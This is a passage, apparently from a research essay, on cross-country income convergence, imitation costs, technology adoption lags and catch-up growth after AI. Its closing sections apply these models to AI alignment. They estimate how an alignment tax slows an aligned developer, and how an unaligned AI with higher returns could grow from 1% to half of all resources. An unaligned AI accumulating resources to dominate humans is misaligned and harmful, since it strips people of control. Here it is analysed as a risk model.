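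Kremer and colleagues say the turn toward convergence may be a blip, although it persists when they exclude countries rich in natural resources. Mendez's *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries* finds divergence from 1960 to 2000 and convergence of similar strength from 2000 to 2019, so there is no detectable relation between starting income and growth over the whole period.

Even when poorer countries grow faster on average, the spread of incomes across countries need not shrink, because wars, booms and policy failures keep opening new gaps while old ones close. Barro found that the spread among 25 countries had stayed roughly stable since 1870. In a set of 34 countries that includes China and India, the spread has fallen since the late 1970s, especially when countries are weighted by population.

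### The dispute over country fixed effects

Daron Acemoglu and Carlos Molina argued that the apparent turn toward convergence was a statistical artefact. Their objection concerns country fixed effects, which are constants that allow each country its own long-run level of income. For example, one country might return to an income of $50,000 after every boom or recession and another to $5,000, with each closing a tenth of any deviation every year. Over a long period, the poor country doesn't grow faster than the rich one, so a regression without fixed effects shows no convergence, even though both countries quickly return to their own levels.

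Acemoglu and Molina (2022), in *Comment*, reanalysed the data with fixed effects and a separate convergence rate for each country. About 88% of the countries converged toward their own levels, at a median rate of 4% a year. Without these adjustments, the estimated rate was practically zero. They also found that countries' rates of convergence toward their own levels hardly changed from decade to decade. They concluded that the bias from leaving out fixed effects had changed over time, making it look as if convergence had begun.

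Kremer and colleagues accept that countries approach their own levels quickly, at 10% a year or more by their estimate. But they wanted to know whether poor countries were gaining on rich ones, and fixed effects, which give each country its own constant, absorb the differences between them. When they let each country's constant change from decade to decade, they found that the constants had become more alike since 1990. In an earlier draft, they had argued against fixed effects on the grounds that the constants were unstable over time, but they withdrew that claim after Acemoglu and Molina showed that the correlation between decades was above 95%.

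Barro had raised a different problem, which is that fixed effects make convergence look faster than it is when the record is short. A country's long-run level is then estimated partly by averaging the same few years, and income above that average tends to be followed by income closer to it. For this reason, he used fixed effects for records of more than a century but avoided them for data that begin in the 1960s. Errors in yearly income figures also make convergence look faster, since an estimate that is too high one year is usually followed by a lower one.

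*The Output Convergence Debate Revisited* (Pesaran and Smith, 2026), the most recent reanalysis, criticises both sides and applies several methods to 157 countries. A simple regression of growth on starting income gives a convergence rate of 0.3% to 0.6% a year for 1990 to 2019. Ordinary fixed effects give about 3% for 1950 to 2019, but that method assumes all countries have the same long-run growth rate and differ only in level. When Pesaran and Smith let countries differ in long-run growth and in how fast they adjust, the average rate rises to about 11%.

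The 11% is the speed at which countries return to their own growth paths after a recession or a boom. At that speed, a country makes up half of a deviation from its path in about six years, which Pesaran and Smith point out is about the length of a business cycle. The figure isn't a sign of strong catch-up, because the paths themselves can keep moving apart.

Neither side's results support strong catch-up between countries. If Acemoglu and Molina are right about the statistics, convergence toward each country's own level didn't speed up around 2000, and much of the apparent global convergence was something else. But the growth rates in the table above don't depend on any regression, and the poorer groups grew faster on average after 2000. Kremer and colleagues more directly address the important question for a laggard, which is whether its long-run path is moving toward the leader's.

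### How weak the brake is

The next table gives the main estimates as half-lives, the time it takes to close half of a gap (ln 2 divided by the yearly rate).

| Estimate | What countries approach | Yearly rate | Half-life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solow formula, α = 1/3 | Their own path | 4% | 17 years |
| Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 98 countries | Their own path | 2% | 35 years |
| Barro, 80 countries since the 1960s | Their own path | 1.7% | 41 years |
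| Kremer and colleagues, 2005–2015 | One another | 0.7% | 99 years |
| Patel and colleagues, 2000–2019 | One another | 0.43% | 163 years |
| Pesaran and Smith, 1990–2019 | One another | 0.3% to 0.6% | 120 to 217 years |
| Pesaran and Smith, separate growth paths | Their own path | 11% | 6 years |

For Patel and colleagues, this gives 163 years instead of 170 because their own formula is slightly different.

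The higher rates all measure how quickly a country approaches its own path. The rates at which countries approach one another are all below 1% a year, even though they come from the period most favourable to convergence.

These regressions have the same shape as Benhabib and Spiegel's intermediate, logarithmic case, so we can also calculate how far behind a lasting handicap would leave a laggard at each rate. If the whole 2% came from copying, a laggard whose own growth was one percentage point slower than the leader's would settle at 61% of the leader's level. If only half came from copying, it would settle at 37%. If all of it came from capital, the laggard would keep falling behind.

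These calculations assume that copying turns a growth gap into a level gap. The regressions behind the 2% rule assume this too. They give every country the same long-run growth rate and treat bad institutions as lowering a country's income level, so they can't be evidence that a lasting handicap leaves long-run growth unaffected. Pesaran and Smith drop the assumption, as do Battisti and colleagues, and neither study finds that all countries eventually keep pace with the frontier.

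### The stall since 2019

The recent convergence has stalled in much of the world. According to the World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (June 2026), developing economies other than China and India are on course to lose nearly a decade of progress toward the incomes of advanced economies. Developing economies as a whole still grow faster, at an expected 3.6% in 2026 compared with 1.5% for advanced economies. But the 3.6% includes large contributions from China and India, and it measures growth in total output, which is faster than growth per person in the many poor countries whose populations are growing quickly.

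According to World Bank figures reported in *World Bank warns the 2020s are becoming a ‘lost decade’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), nearly half of developing economies have failed to narrow the gap with the richest countries since 2019, and by the end of 2026 a quarter of developing economies and a third of low-income ones will be poorer than before the pandemic.

The poorest countries have done worst. In the World Bank's *The post-pandemic recovery*, Ayhan Kose and Jiwon Lee report that the income gap between low-income and advanced economies widened by about 10% between 2019 and 2025. If the ratio of incomes rose by that much, incomes in advanced economies grew about 1.6 percentage points a year faster, which is a quicker divergence than the long one Pritchett measured.

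The stall is only weak evidence that copying itself has become harder. The World Bank blames the pandemic, inflation, high interest rates, debt and a conflict in the Middle East that has raised energy prices. A country can know about a better method and still be unable to borrow money to buy the equipment. But poor countries gained on rich ones for roughly two decades after 2000 and many then stopped, which counts against treating those gains as proof of a lasting change.

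### Firms and AI systems

AI developers are more like manufacturers in one industry than like whole countries. They use similar hardware and sell competing products, so Rodrik's result may be a better guide to them than the slow convergence of national incomes. But De Long's objection also applies here. A list of today's leading AI developers leaves out those that fell behind and gave up, so catching up will look more reliable than it is.

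Countries also survive being behind. A country with a tenth of the leader's income usually keeps its land and people and can wait decades for conditions to improve. A firm in the same position may go bankrupt or be bought by the leader. Catch-up growth that halves the gap every 35 years is of little use to a party that can't last that long.

Most of these studies give each country equal weight and measure income per person. A country can catch up by this measure while its share of world output falls, if its population grows more slowly than others'. Separating income from population makes less sense for an AI system, because a richer system can run more copies of itself. The strategy-stealing argument also depends on shares of the total, not on income per person.

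Countries have also copied each other's policies. Poor countries began to catch up after many of them had adopted the schooling, trade rules and monetary policies of richer ones, and Kremer and colleagues think this removed part of what had held them back. An aligned AI can't catch up this way if its handicap comes from the constraints that keep it aligned. Its developers want to keep those constraints, so it most resembles a country that imports foreign machinery but leaves its institutions unchanged.

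## What copying costs and how long it takes

A country that imports foreign machinery often has to change something at home before the machinery becomes profitable. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962) that industrialisation in a backward country tends to differ in both speed and structure from industrialisation in an advanced one. A latecomer can borrow methods that the pioneers had to invent, but it has to find substitutes for whatever it lacks that the pioneers had. Fishlow's (2003) review of the book gives the main examples. England industrialised through free markets. Germany was short of capital, which large banks supplied. Russia was further behind, so the state played a much larger direct role.

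Where the substitutes worked, later starters grew faster. Fishlow objects that Gerschenkron's theory largely leaves out countries that tried to catch up and failed. Gerschenkron treated Austria as a failure, but most of his cases were successes, so he explained how latecomers catch up (a high catch-up rate, c, in the earlier models) better than why many don't (a low c).

In *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, Abramovitz (1986) attributed a lagging country's potential for faster growth to the outdated methods built into its machines. Suppose the best machines on sale improve by 2% a year. A leader that replaces a 20-year-old machine, the best available when it was bought, gets one that is 49% more productive. If a laggard's 20-year-old machine was already 15 years out of date when it was bought, the new one is twice as productive. The laggard gains more from the same purchase,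 but the gain shrinks as its machines approach the frontier.

Countries usually fall behind for a reason, and that reason may also keep them from using new technology well. Abramovitz therefore added a condition for catching up, which he called "social capability". It includes technical skill, experience in running and financing large firms, and openness to new competitors. He thought a country's prospects were best when it was "technologically backward but socially advanced". He admitted that "no one knows just what it means or how to measure it". This is a serious weakness, because people can use a condition that nobody can measure to explain any outcome after the fact.

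Abramovitz studied 16 countries between 1870 and 1979. All were rich by the end, so De Long's objection applies, as Abramovitz recognised. The changes over time within this group are more informative. The rank correlation between starting productivity and later growth would be −1 if less productive countries always grew faster than more productive ones. It was −0.59 from 1870 to 1913, +0.48 from 1938 to 1950 and −0.92 from 1950 to 1979. Abramovitz's explanation for the postwar catch-up is that the Second World War had widened the gap behind the United States by 39%, the laggards had more schooling and industrial experience than before, and open trade and stable money let them use it. The same countries copied slowly for decades and then quickly, so c can change a great deal even where the methods available to copy are much the same.

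### Absorptive capacity

In 1990, Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal used the term absorptive capacity for a firm's ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge. They argued that this ability depends on what the firm already knows about the same field. A firm that stops doing research becomes worse at judging which of its rivals' discoveries matter. Howitt and Mayer-Foulkes quote their warning that too little early investment "may foreclose the future development of a technical capability".

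Doing research may help firms and countries copy technology sooner. In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, the economist Edwin Mansfield reports that firms that spend relatively more on research and development tend to adopt other people's technology sooner. Countries that spend more on research in an industry also start making its new products sooner, even when the products come from elsewhere. Mansfield describes research as a window on what others are doing. Firms that do a lot of research may also be better managed in other ways, so these comparisons don't prove that the research itself speeds up copying.

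The Green Revolution, when high-yielding seeds spread through Indian agriculture, provides a more direct case. Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson (2026), in *Technology and Economic Development*, review studies of it by Andrew Foster and Mark Rosenzweig. Farmers adopted the seeds slowly because they did not know how to use them, and they learned from their own experience and from watching their neighbours. The new seeds also raised the returns to schooling, as Nelson and Phelps would have expected.

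A World Bank discussion of the Soviet economy describes the economist David Granick's view that introducing advanced techniques too early may slow long-term growth. On this view, borrowed technology can't make up for a basic shortage of technical and managerial skill, which is nearly the opposite of what Gerschenkron hoped.

If absorptive capacity comes partly from research, a laggard's own-growth rate, g, and its catch-up rate, c, are linked. A laggard that closes its laboratories and relies on copying saves money at first, but c may then fall along with g.

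### The price of imitation

Even a laggard with the right skills has to pay to copy. In 1981, Mansfield and colleagues published the first measurements of this cost. They asked large firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries about 48 new products. For each product, they compared what the innovator had spent to bring it to market with what a rival would spend to imitate it legally. Both totals included everything from applied research to building the plant and starting to sell.

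On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long. But for about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much. No imitator had yet appeared for 14 of the 48 products, so the figures for those are estimates by the innovators, who might well overestimate how hard their products are to copy.

About one product in seven cost at least as much to copy as to invent. In many of these cases, long experience with related products had given the innovator know-how that did not appear in any patent. Economists call this tacit knowledge. A rival can read the patent and take the product apart, but still has to learn by trial and error how to make it reliably and cheaply.

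Patents were a fairly weak barrier to imitation. They raised its cost by a median of 11% overall, about 30% in drugs and 7% in electronics and machinery. Rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Two unpatented products would have been cheaper to copy if patented, because the innovator would have had to disclose secret information. *Innovation Versus Imitation* (1991), a study of Swiss firms, also found that patents tend to raise the cost and time of imitation, and that products that cost more to imitate take longer to imitate.

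Know-how spreads faster when its owner wants to share it. Mansfield reports that in the 1960s, about 27% of the technology American multinationals passed to their subsidiaries in other developed countries was less than five years old, compared with about 75% between 1969 and 1978. A subsidiary can ask the inventors for help, while a rival usually has to hire them away or work without their help.

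### Methods that suit the leader

A lagging country may understand a method and be able to pay for it, yet gain little from using it. In a 1998 model by Susanto Basu and David Weil, each technology works best with a certain amount of capital per worker, so a workshop that uses hand tools gains nothing from an improvement to industrial robots. Daron Acemoglu and Fabrizio Zilibotti similarly argued in 2001 that rich countries design technology for their own skilled workers, so countries with fewer skilled workers get less out of it even if they can copy it freely.

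Abramovitz thought this helped the United States stay ahead for so long. Between 1870 and 1929, the most promising new methods saved labour, used a lot of capital and raw materials, and were most profitable at a large scale. America had plentiful land and minerals and a big market with fairly uniform tastes. European firms could study the same methods, but they had less of what made them profitable.

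Researchers can measure the mismatch more precisely in agriculture, because the pests that attack a crop differ from place to place. *Inappropriate Technology* (Moscona and Sastry, 2025) uses data on plant varieties, patents and the global range of crop pests. Moscona (2023) gives some of the patent counts. Inventors worldwide had taken out an average of 57.2 patents for each pest found in the United States and 11.1 for each pest not found there. Among pests found in only one country, the average was 42.1 for American pests, 1.9 for Indian ones and 1.0 for Brazilian ones.

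CGIAR, a partnership of agricultural research centres, describes how biotechnology companies have developed maize that resists the corn rootworm, a pest of the northern hemisphere. This maize does not protect farmers in sub-Saharan Africa from the maize stalk borer, which attacks crops there. The large companies at the research frontier have not worked on that pest.

Moscona and Sastry found that fewer plant varieties move between countries whose pests differ more. They estimate that this mismatch explains 15–20% of the differences between countries in agricultural productivity. The share is probably smaller in industries where the local environment matters less, since a machine tool works much the same way in any factory with reliable power. Acemoglu (2022) nevertheless expects the mismatch between technologies and the places that adopt them to grow, partly because genetic engineering and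 large data sets let firms tailor products more closely to their intended customers.

Acemoglu, Akcigit and Johnson combine these obstacles in one model. Low absorptive capacity, poor institutions, unsuitable technology and lack of credit each slow adoption and leave a country poorer relative to the frontier, but none of them lowers its long-run growth rate. They point out that the world distribution of income has been fairly stable since the 1950s. But the result about growth rates holds only if there is no limit on how fast a country can copy.

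### How long new methods take to arrive

Together, these obstacles determine how much one country gains from another's discoveries. In 1995, David Coe and Elhanan Helpman found that a country's productivity rises with its trading partners' research as well as its own. For *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run* (2026), Buera, Kornejew and colleagues used language models to find 54,079 innovations in Wikipedia articles and record where and when each one first appeared.

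Over the past three centuries, one or two countries have produced half of the world's innovations with less than 10% of its population. Other countries' growth tended to rise after the leading country innovated more. Australia, Canada, Austria and Belgium have always had few innovations per person but became rich anyway. Copying must therefore be able to bring a country most of the way to the frontier, though it often doesn't. In the model that Buera and colleagues fitted to 63 countries, barriers to adopting foreign ideas explain nearly nine-tenths of the variation in output per person by 1900. They infer these barriers from the pattern of output and innovation, so the estimate depends on the model being right.

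Adoption is hard to date because few countries recorded who first used a new machine. In 2010, Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn inferred adoption dates by comparing how use of a technology grew in different countries. If we plot the number of telephone lines relative to national income, on a logarithmic scale, against time, each country's curve rises steeply at first and then flattens, and the curves have nearly the same shape. The curve is further to the right for a country that got the telephone later, so the horizontal distance between curves gives the adoption lag. It is lower for a country that uses telephones less, so the vertical distance gives the intensity of use once the technology has arrived.

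Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, applied this to 25 technologies in 139 countries. On average, a country adopted a technology 42 years after its invention and used it 47% as intensively as Western countries did. These averages include Western countries, so the rest of the world had a longer average lag and a lower average intensity. The table shows some of the technologies.

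| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) | Average intensity of use, relative to the West |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mule spindles | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 110 | 75% |
| Telegraph | 1835 | 46 | 71% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 49 | 34% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Synthetic fibre | 1931 | 29 | 47% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

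Adoption lags shrank everywhere, and faster outside the West, so poorer countries now adopt new technologies sooner after richer ones do. But the gap in how intensively they use them widened. By Comin and Mestieri's estimated trend, non-Western countries used technologies invented in 1820 about 55% as intensively as Western countries did, and those invented in 1983 only about 24% as intensively.

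To see how much this mattered, they put both trends into a growth model. The ratio of average income in Western countries to that in other countries rose from 1.9 in 1820 to 7.2 in 2000, an increase they put at 3.9-fold. The model produces a 2.9-fold increase, about 75% of the real one. Differences in lags account for a significant part of the nineteenth-century divergence, and differences in intensity account for the divergence in the twentieth.

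The fall in adoption lags is probably somewhat exaggerated. A technology invented in 1983 can't show a lag of fifty years in data that end soon after 2000, and countries that had not yet adopted it are missing from its average. These limits affect slow adopters most, so they also make the gap in lags appear to close faster than it did. The trend in intensity is uneven. Most of the drop in the table comes between the telegraph and the telephone, and personal computers do better than cars. Comin and Mestieri considered a single drop around 1860 but found that a steady decline fits the data better.

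They don't try to explain why intensity diverged. Lower incomes alone don't explain it, because the method adjusts for income, and the trends remain when they let the demand for technology rise faster than income. Possible reasons include missing complements (a car is of little use without roads), lack of credit, and interest groups that limit a technology's use. Even profitable methods can spread poorly. Acemoglu and colleagues describe research by Esther Duflo and others in western Kenya, where many farmers did not buy fertiliser that apparently would have paid for itself. They did buy it when offered free delivery for a short time just after the harvest.

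To keep up, a laggard has to use new methods widely as well as get them early. If a tenth of its factories adopt every new process within a year and the rest never do, it still falls behind, even though it has almost no adoption lag.

### Leading and lagging firms

Copying can be slow even among firms in the same industry and country, which share much of what differs between nations, including laws, schools, climate and banks. Mansfield found that it usually took more than ten years from the first commercial use of an important technique until all the major American firms in the industry were using it. His examples come from coal, steel, railways and brewing, and include the continuous mining machine. Firms that started late tended to replace their old methods faster than the early adopters had.

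More recently, the best firms seem to have become harder to catch. In work at the OECD, Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal found that the most productive firms in each industry worldwide had pulled away from the rest since the early 2000s. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates proposed in 2021 that knowledge now spreads less easily from leading firms to laggards. They linked this to two other US trends, the growing concentration of sales in large firms and the slowing entry and growth of new firms.

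The movement of inventors might be part of the reason. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a study by Akcigit and Nathan Goldschlag, which found that inventors increasingly work for large established firms. Inventors who move to these firms earn more but innovate less afterward. If know-how is mostly in people's heads, a leader can slow copying by hiring the people a laggard would need.

The competing explanation is that copying is as easy as ever but the leaders have sped up. Software is expensive to develop but cheap to reuse, so a large firm can spread the cost over more customers and afford improvements that a small firm can't. Some of the gap might also reflect pricing power rather than productivity. Economists usually calculate productivity from revenue, so a firm that gains the power to raise its prices appears more productive even if its methods stay the same.

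We can't tell which explanation is right from the size of the gap alone. In the earlier example of the exponential form, the laggard settled at 83% of the leader's productivity. It would settle at 71% if its catch-up rate halved from 5% to 2.5%, or if the growth gap doubled instead. But after a setback, it would need about 20 years to make up half of the lost ground with the halved catch-up rate, and about 10 with the doubled growth gap. So a test would have to measure how fast firms recover after falling behind, as well as how far behind they are.

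### When to stop imitating

A party that only copies can't pass the leader, because it has nothing left to copy once it draws level. Leadership does change, though, as when the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century. Buera and colleagues estimate that both countries rose to the lead mainly because their own research became more productive, rather than because they had unusually good access to foreign ideas. They also find that barriers to building on foreign ideas in research tend to be higher than barriers to using them in production, so a country can be good at adopting foreign technology and still be poorly prepared to improve on it.

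Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and Zilibotti modelled the choice between the two activities in 2006. In a simplified version, a country's productivity next year is

ηF + γA

where F is the productivity of the frontier this year and A is the country's own. The number η measures how much it gains by imitating the frontier, and γ how well it builds on what it already has. A strategy of imitation has a higher η and a lower γ than a strategy of innovation. Imitation might mean long-term investment by large, protected firms, while innovation requires more competition and more careful selection of managers.

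Suppose the frontier grows at 2% a year, imitation has an η of 0.05 and a γ of 0.96, and innovation has an η of 0.02 and a γ of 1. The table shows how fast the country grows under each strategy.

| Country's productivity relative to the frontier | Growth under imitation | Growth under innovation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| 75% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 83% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The country should imitate until it reaches 75% of the frontier and then switch to innovation. Switching lets it eventually converge fully, whereas if it only imitates, it settles at 83% of the frontier, where imitation makes it grow only as fast as the frontier does. The best time to switch depends on these invented numbers, but imitation should still come first as long as it gains more from the frontier than innovation does and innovation makes better use of what the country already has.

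Some countries may fail to switch because firms that grew large under imitation can use their money and influence to protect the policies that favour them. Acemoglu and colleagues mention this as one possible explanation of the "middle-income trap", in which a country grows quickly for a time and then stalls while still much poorer than the richest countries.

A laggard can also get ahead by adopting a technology the leader doesn't want. Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) modelled this in *Leapfrogging in International Competition*. A new technology may at first be worse than the old one for people with long experience of the old one, so the leader has good reason not to switch. A laggard with less experience and lower wages gives up less by switching, so it takes up the new technology, learns to use it well and passes the leader. This can happen only when a sufficiently different technology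 comes along, so a laggard can't count on it.

### What copying does to the leader

So far the leader's own-growth rate has been held constant whatever the laggard does. But cheap copying gives a firm less reason to innovate, and Barro and Sala-i-Martin built this into their 1997 model. In that model, if leaders have no secure rights to their inventions abroad, they invent too little and their followers copy too much. Free copying then narrows the gap by speeding up the laggard and slowing the leader, but it also slows the frontier on which the laggard's future growth depends.

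How much copying slows the leader seems to vary a lot between industries. Firms told Mansfield and colleagues that they would not have introduced about half of their patented innovations without patent protection. Most of that half were drugs, which a rival can often analyse and reproduce at little cost. Outside the drug industry, the share was less than a quarter. In a later survey of 100 American firms, every respondent in office equipment, motor vehicles, rubber and textiles said patents had not been essential to any invention it brought to market between 1981 and 1983. Firms in most industries keep innovating even though rivals can copy an innovation for about two-thirds of its original cost, because they expect to earn enough before the imitators arrive.

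This effect on incentives assumes that the leader profits by selling what it invents. A leader that improves its methods only for its own use loses no sales when someone copies them. It also gives imitators less to work with. Mansfield's 48 products were on the market, where a rival could buy one and take it apart. A process kept in-house would probably take longer and cost more to copy, so his averages are likely too optimistic for a laggard whose rival doesn't need customers.

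## Fixed delays when growth speeds up

Mansfield's imitators and the late adopters in Comin and Mestieri's data were all behind by some number of years. How much such a delay costs depends on how far the leader gets in that time. Suppose a laggard follows exactly the same path as the leader, D years later, as in the simpler of Nelson and Phelps's two models. If the leader's productivity grows at rate g, the ratio of the leader's productivity to the laggard's is

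e^(gD)

With a ten-year delay, the ratio between the leader and the laggard is 1.35 at 3% growth and about 6 at 18% growth. To keep the ratio at 1.35 when growth is 18%, the laggard would have to cut its delay to 20 months.

This is a level gap, since both parties end up growing at the same rate, but it widens while growth is speeding up. If the leader's annual growth jumps from 3% to 18%, the laggard keeps growing at 3% for another ten years, 15 percentage points slower than the leader. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), a post from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), compares this to a bicycle race that reaches a downhill stretch. Two riders 30 seconds apart are 250 metres apart at 30 kilometres an hour and 500 metres apart at 60.

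The models with a catch-up rate have the same problem. In the earlier example, a laggard with a growth gap of one point and a catch-up rate of 5% settled at 83% of the leader's productivity. Suppose AI makes innovation six times as fast for both, which widens the growth gap to six points. If the catch-up rate stays at 5%, the laggard settles at 45% in the exponential form and falls further and further behind in the logistic form. If copying also becomes six times as fast, the catch-up rate is 30% and the laggard stays at 83%. So the laggard keeps its relative position only if copying speeds up as much as innovation does.

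### Automation that arrives ten years late

*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) sets out the model behind the Coefficient Giving post. In the model, production consists of many tasks, and firms automate each task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. A robot that costs $50,000 a year to own and run would save money if it replaced a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000 a year, but not if it replaced one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000. Machines also tend to be more expensive to use in poor countries, which have higher interest rates, less reliable electricity and fewer engineers. The world's 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1% of global data-centre capacity, according to World Bank figures in Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity*.

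In the model, the cost of machines falls at the same steady rate everywhere. Each task therefore becomes worth automating in the poor country a fixed number of years after it does at the frontier. The delay is

D = h × log₂(R)

where h is the time machine costs take to halve, and R measures how much less favourable the cost of machines relative to labour is in the poor country. If it is ten times less favourable and machine costs halve every three years, the delay is about ten years. R is smaller than the gap in wages suggests, because what matters is the cost of a finished piece of work. An accountant in Malawi may earn a thirtieth as much as one in Seattle but also process fewer accounts.

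As machines take over more tasks, growth at the frontier rises from 2% to 18% a year over 15 years. Latham-Proença isolates the effect of the delay by comparing two versions of the same developing country, one that gets the extra growth at once and one that gets it ten years later. At any time, the logarithm of the ratio of their incomes equals the first version's total extra growth over the previous ten years.

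With the model's central settings, the version without a delay is 4% richer after five years, 40% richer after ten and 2.7 times as rich after fifteen. By then, growth at the frontier has stopped rising, but the gap widens for ten more years because the delayed version has not yet reached full speed. From year 25, both versions grow at the same rate and the ratio stays at

e^(BD)

where B is the extra growth that AI brings. With B at 16 percentage points and D at ten years, this is e^1.6, or 4.95.

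The delayed version's income still grows to about five times its starting level by year 25, compared with about 26 times without the delay.

### How solid the fivefold gap is

The model's main inputs are assumptions. Latham-Proença takes the 18% growth rate from a simulation of a fully automated economy by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and uses it as a published benchmark, not as an estimate. The 15-year takeoff is a loosely held guess. The central settings also assume that machines eventually take over every task, for which there is "no useful point estimate". The ten-year delay has the most evidence behind it. It starts from the gap of six to eight years between fast and slow adopters of recent digital technologies in Comin and Mestieri's data, and adds a few years because poor countries use new technologies less intensively.

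The next table shows how the final ratio changes when one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Extra growth, B (percentage points) | Delay, D (years) | Final ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central settings | 16 | 10 | 5.0 |
| Machines take over three-quarters of the remaining human tasks | 10.1 | 10 | 2.7 |
| Machines take over half of them | 5.7 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Growth under full automation is 30% | 28 | 10 | 16 |
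| Shorter delay | 16 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Longer delay | 16 | 20 | 25 |

If AI has little effect on growth, the delay hardly matters. In the modest scenario in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), AI adds less than half a percentage point to yearly growth by 2030. If the boost stayed that size, a ten-year delay would lower income by about 5%. Even very capable AI might take a long time to speed up growth. Jones (*A.I. and Our Economic Future*, 2026) compares the tasks that machines can't yet do to the weak links of a chain, and argues that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of them.

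The delay may also shrink as progress speeds up. In the model, the lengths of the takeoff and the delay both depend on how fast machine costs fall. If costs halved every 18 months instead of every three years, the takeoff would last about seven and a half years and the delay would last five years. Growth would still end up at 18%, so the final ratio would be 2.2 instead of 5. By this reasoning, a faster takeoff to the same final growth rate is better for the laggard. The danger is a high final growth rate combined with a delay with some other cause, such as a shortage of power stations or a law that takes years to change.

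AI might shorten some of those other delays too. A Nigerian firm that lacks the engineers to run a chemical plant might get the expertise from an AI model. Coefficient Giving considers this a reason for hope but doubts that it outweighs expensive machines, low wages and missing infrastructure. High returns also give a stronger reason to adopt quickly, but that helps little if a country can't get the machines.

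In the model, the ratio stays at 4.95 after year 25 as long as growth stays high. If AI's boost to growth later fades, the gap closes, because the delayed country keeps growing fast for ten years after the frontier slows. The gap keeps widening if growth never settles at a constant rate, which Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider possible once AI automates research (*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, 2026). The laggard could also outgrow the frontier while growth is still high, but Latham-Proença thinks this would require growth to come mainly from ideas that anyone can copy for free. By contrast, a laggard has to buy machines from their owners.

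All of this assumes that the laggard eventually gets the whole boost. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft of the post, objected that many countries never completed earlier technological transitions, and that much of the world still hasn't fully adopted electricity or learned to use computers effectively. If the frontier automated everything and grew at 18%, while the laggard stopped after automating three-quarters of the remaining tasks and grew at 12.1%, the gap between them would double every 12 years for as long as those rates lasted. Coefficient Giving accepts that it is probably too optimistic to assume full adoption.

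### Why a level gap can turn back into a growth gap

A party can fall behind in this way even if it automates everything, because its machines may be less productive. In an ordinary economy, less productive machines make a party poorer but don't permanently slow its growth, because returns to capital diminish. Davidson explains in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) that accumulating capital can't sustain growth by itself when the number of workers is fixed.

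In an AK economy, output is A times the capital stock K, so the thousandth machine adds as much output as the first. In Aghion and Howitt's textbook version, this happens because people learn by doing as they accumulate capital. It could also happen if machines replace human workers completely and can build more machines. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe A in that case as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

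If a party invests a share s of its output and a fraction δ of its capital wears out each year, its capital and output both grow at the rate

sA − δ

The productivity of capital now sets the growth rate. With s at 25%, δ at 5% and A at 0.92, the leader grows at 18% a year. A laggard with five-sixths of that productivity, or an A of about 0.77, grows at 14.2%. Copying settled at the same productivity gap in the earlier example with a catch-up rate of 5%, where the gap did no further harm. Now it slows the laggard's growth by 3.8 points a year, so the laggard's wealth relative to the leader's halves every 18 years. If the two start out equal, the laggard has a third of their combined wealth after 18 years and 2% after a century.

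The exact figures depend on how the economy reaches 18% growth. Korinek and Suh combine a lower A of 0.5 with a saving rate of 56% and depreciation of 10%. With those numbers, the same productivity shortfall lowers the laggard's growth by 4.7 points, and its relative wealth halves in 15 years. In general, the growth gap is the proportional shortfall in A multiplied by the leader's growth rate before depreciation, sA, so a given shortfall widens the gap more when the leader grows faster.

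The alignment tax, which seemed at first to create only a level gap, can therefore slow growth. If a developer needs 10% more computing power to make each model safe, its capital consists of computing power, and it reinvests at the rates in the first example, it grows 2.1 percentage points a year more slowly than a rival without the tax. Its wealth relative to the rival's halves in 33 years. Strategy-stealing also looks harder. An unaligned AI that starts with 1% of resources and gets 20% more from its capital reaches half of all resources in about 120 years, instead of staying at about 1.2% of output.

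If A has stopped rising at the frontier and the laggard can copy everything, the laggard will eventually catch up and the growth gap will disappear. The laggard can therefore stay at five-sixths of the leader's productivity for only two reasons. It may be unable or unwilling to use some of the leader's methods, as an aligned AI might be, or the leader may keep improving its methods while the laggard copies them late. In the second case, A rises and the growth gap widens. If A rises by 3% a year, it doubles in 23 years. The leader then grows at 41% and the laggard at 33%, so the growth gap has doubled from 3.8 points to 7.7 even though the ratio between their productivities hasn't changed.

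A pure delay is less harmful than a permanent shortfall. If the laggard eventually reaches the same A as the leader and saves as much, both then grow at the same rate and their shares stay constant. Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century* describes a similar end to international catch-up. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly because imported equipment and know-how made their underused labour much more productive. Once machines replace labour, that advantage disappears, and countries' incomes per person stay roughly proportional to the capital per person they started with. This would leave countries like Mali relatively poor, but constant shares are enough for the strategy-stealing argument, because humans who start with 99% of all resources only need to keep their share.

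Copying doesn't remove differences in saving. The laggard in the first example could match the leader's growth of 18% by investing 30% of its output instead of 25%. But the leader can also invest more. An unaligned AI that cares only about the distant future might reinvest almost everything, while humans want to consume some of what their AI produces. Trammell argues that in such an economy nearly all wealth eventually goes to those who start out rich, save the most and invest for the highest long-run returns.

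### The vanishing brake

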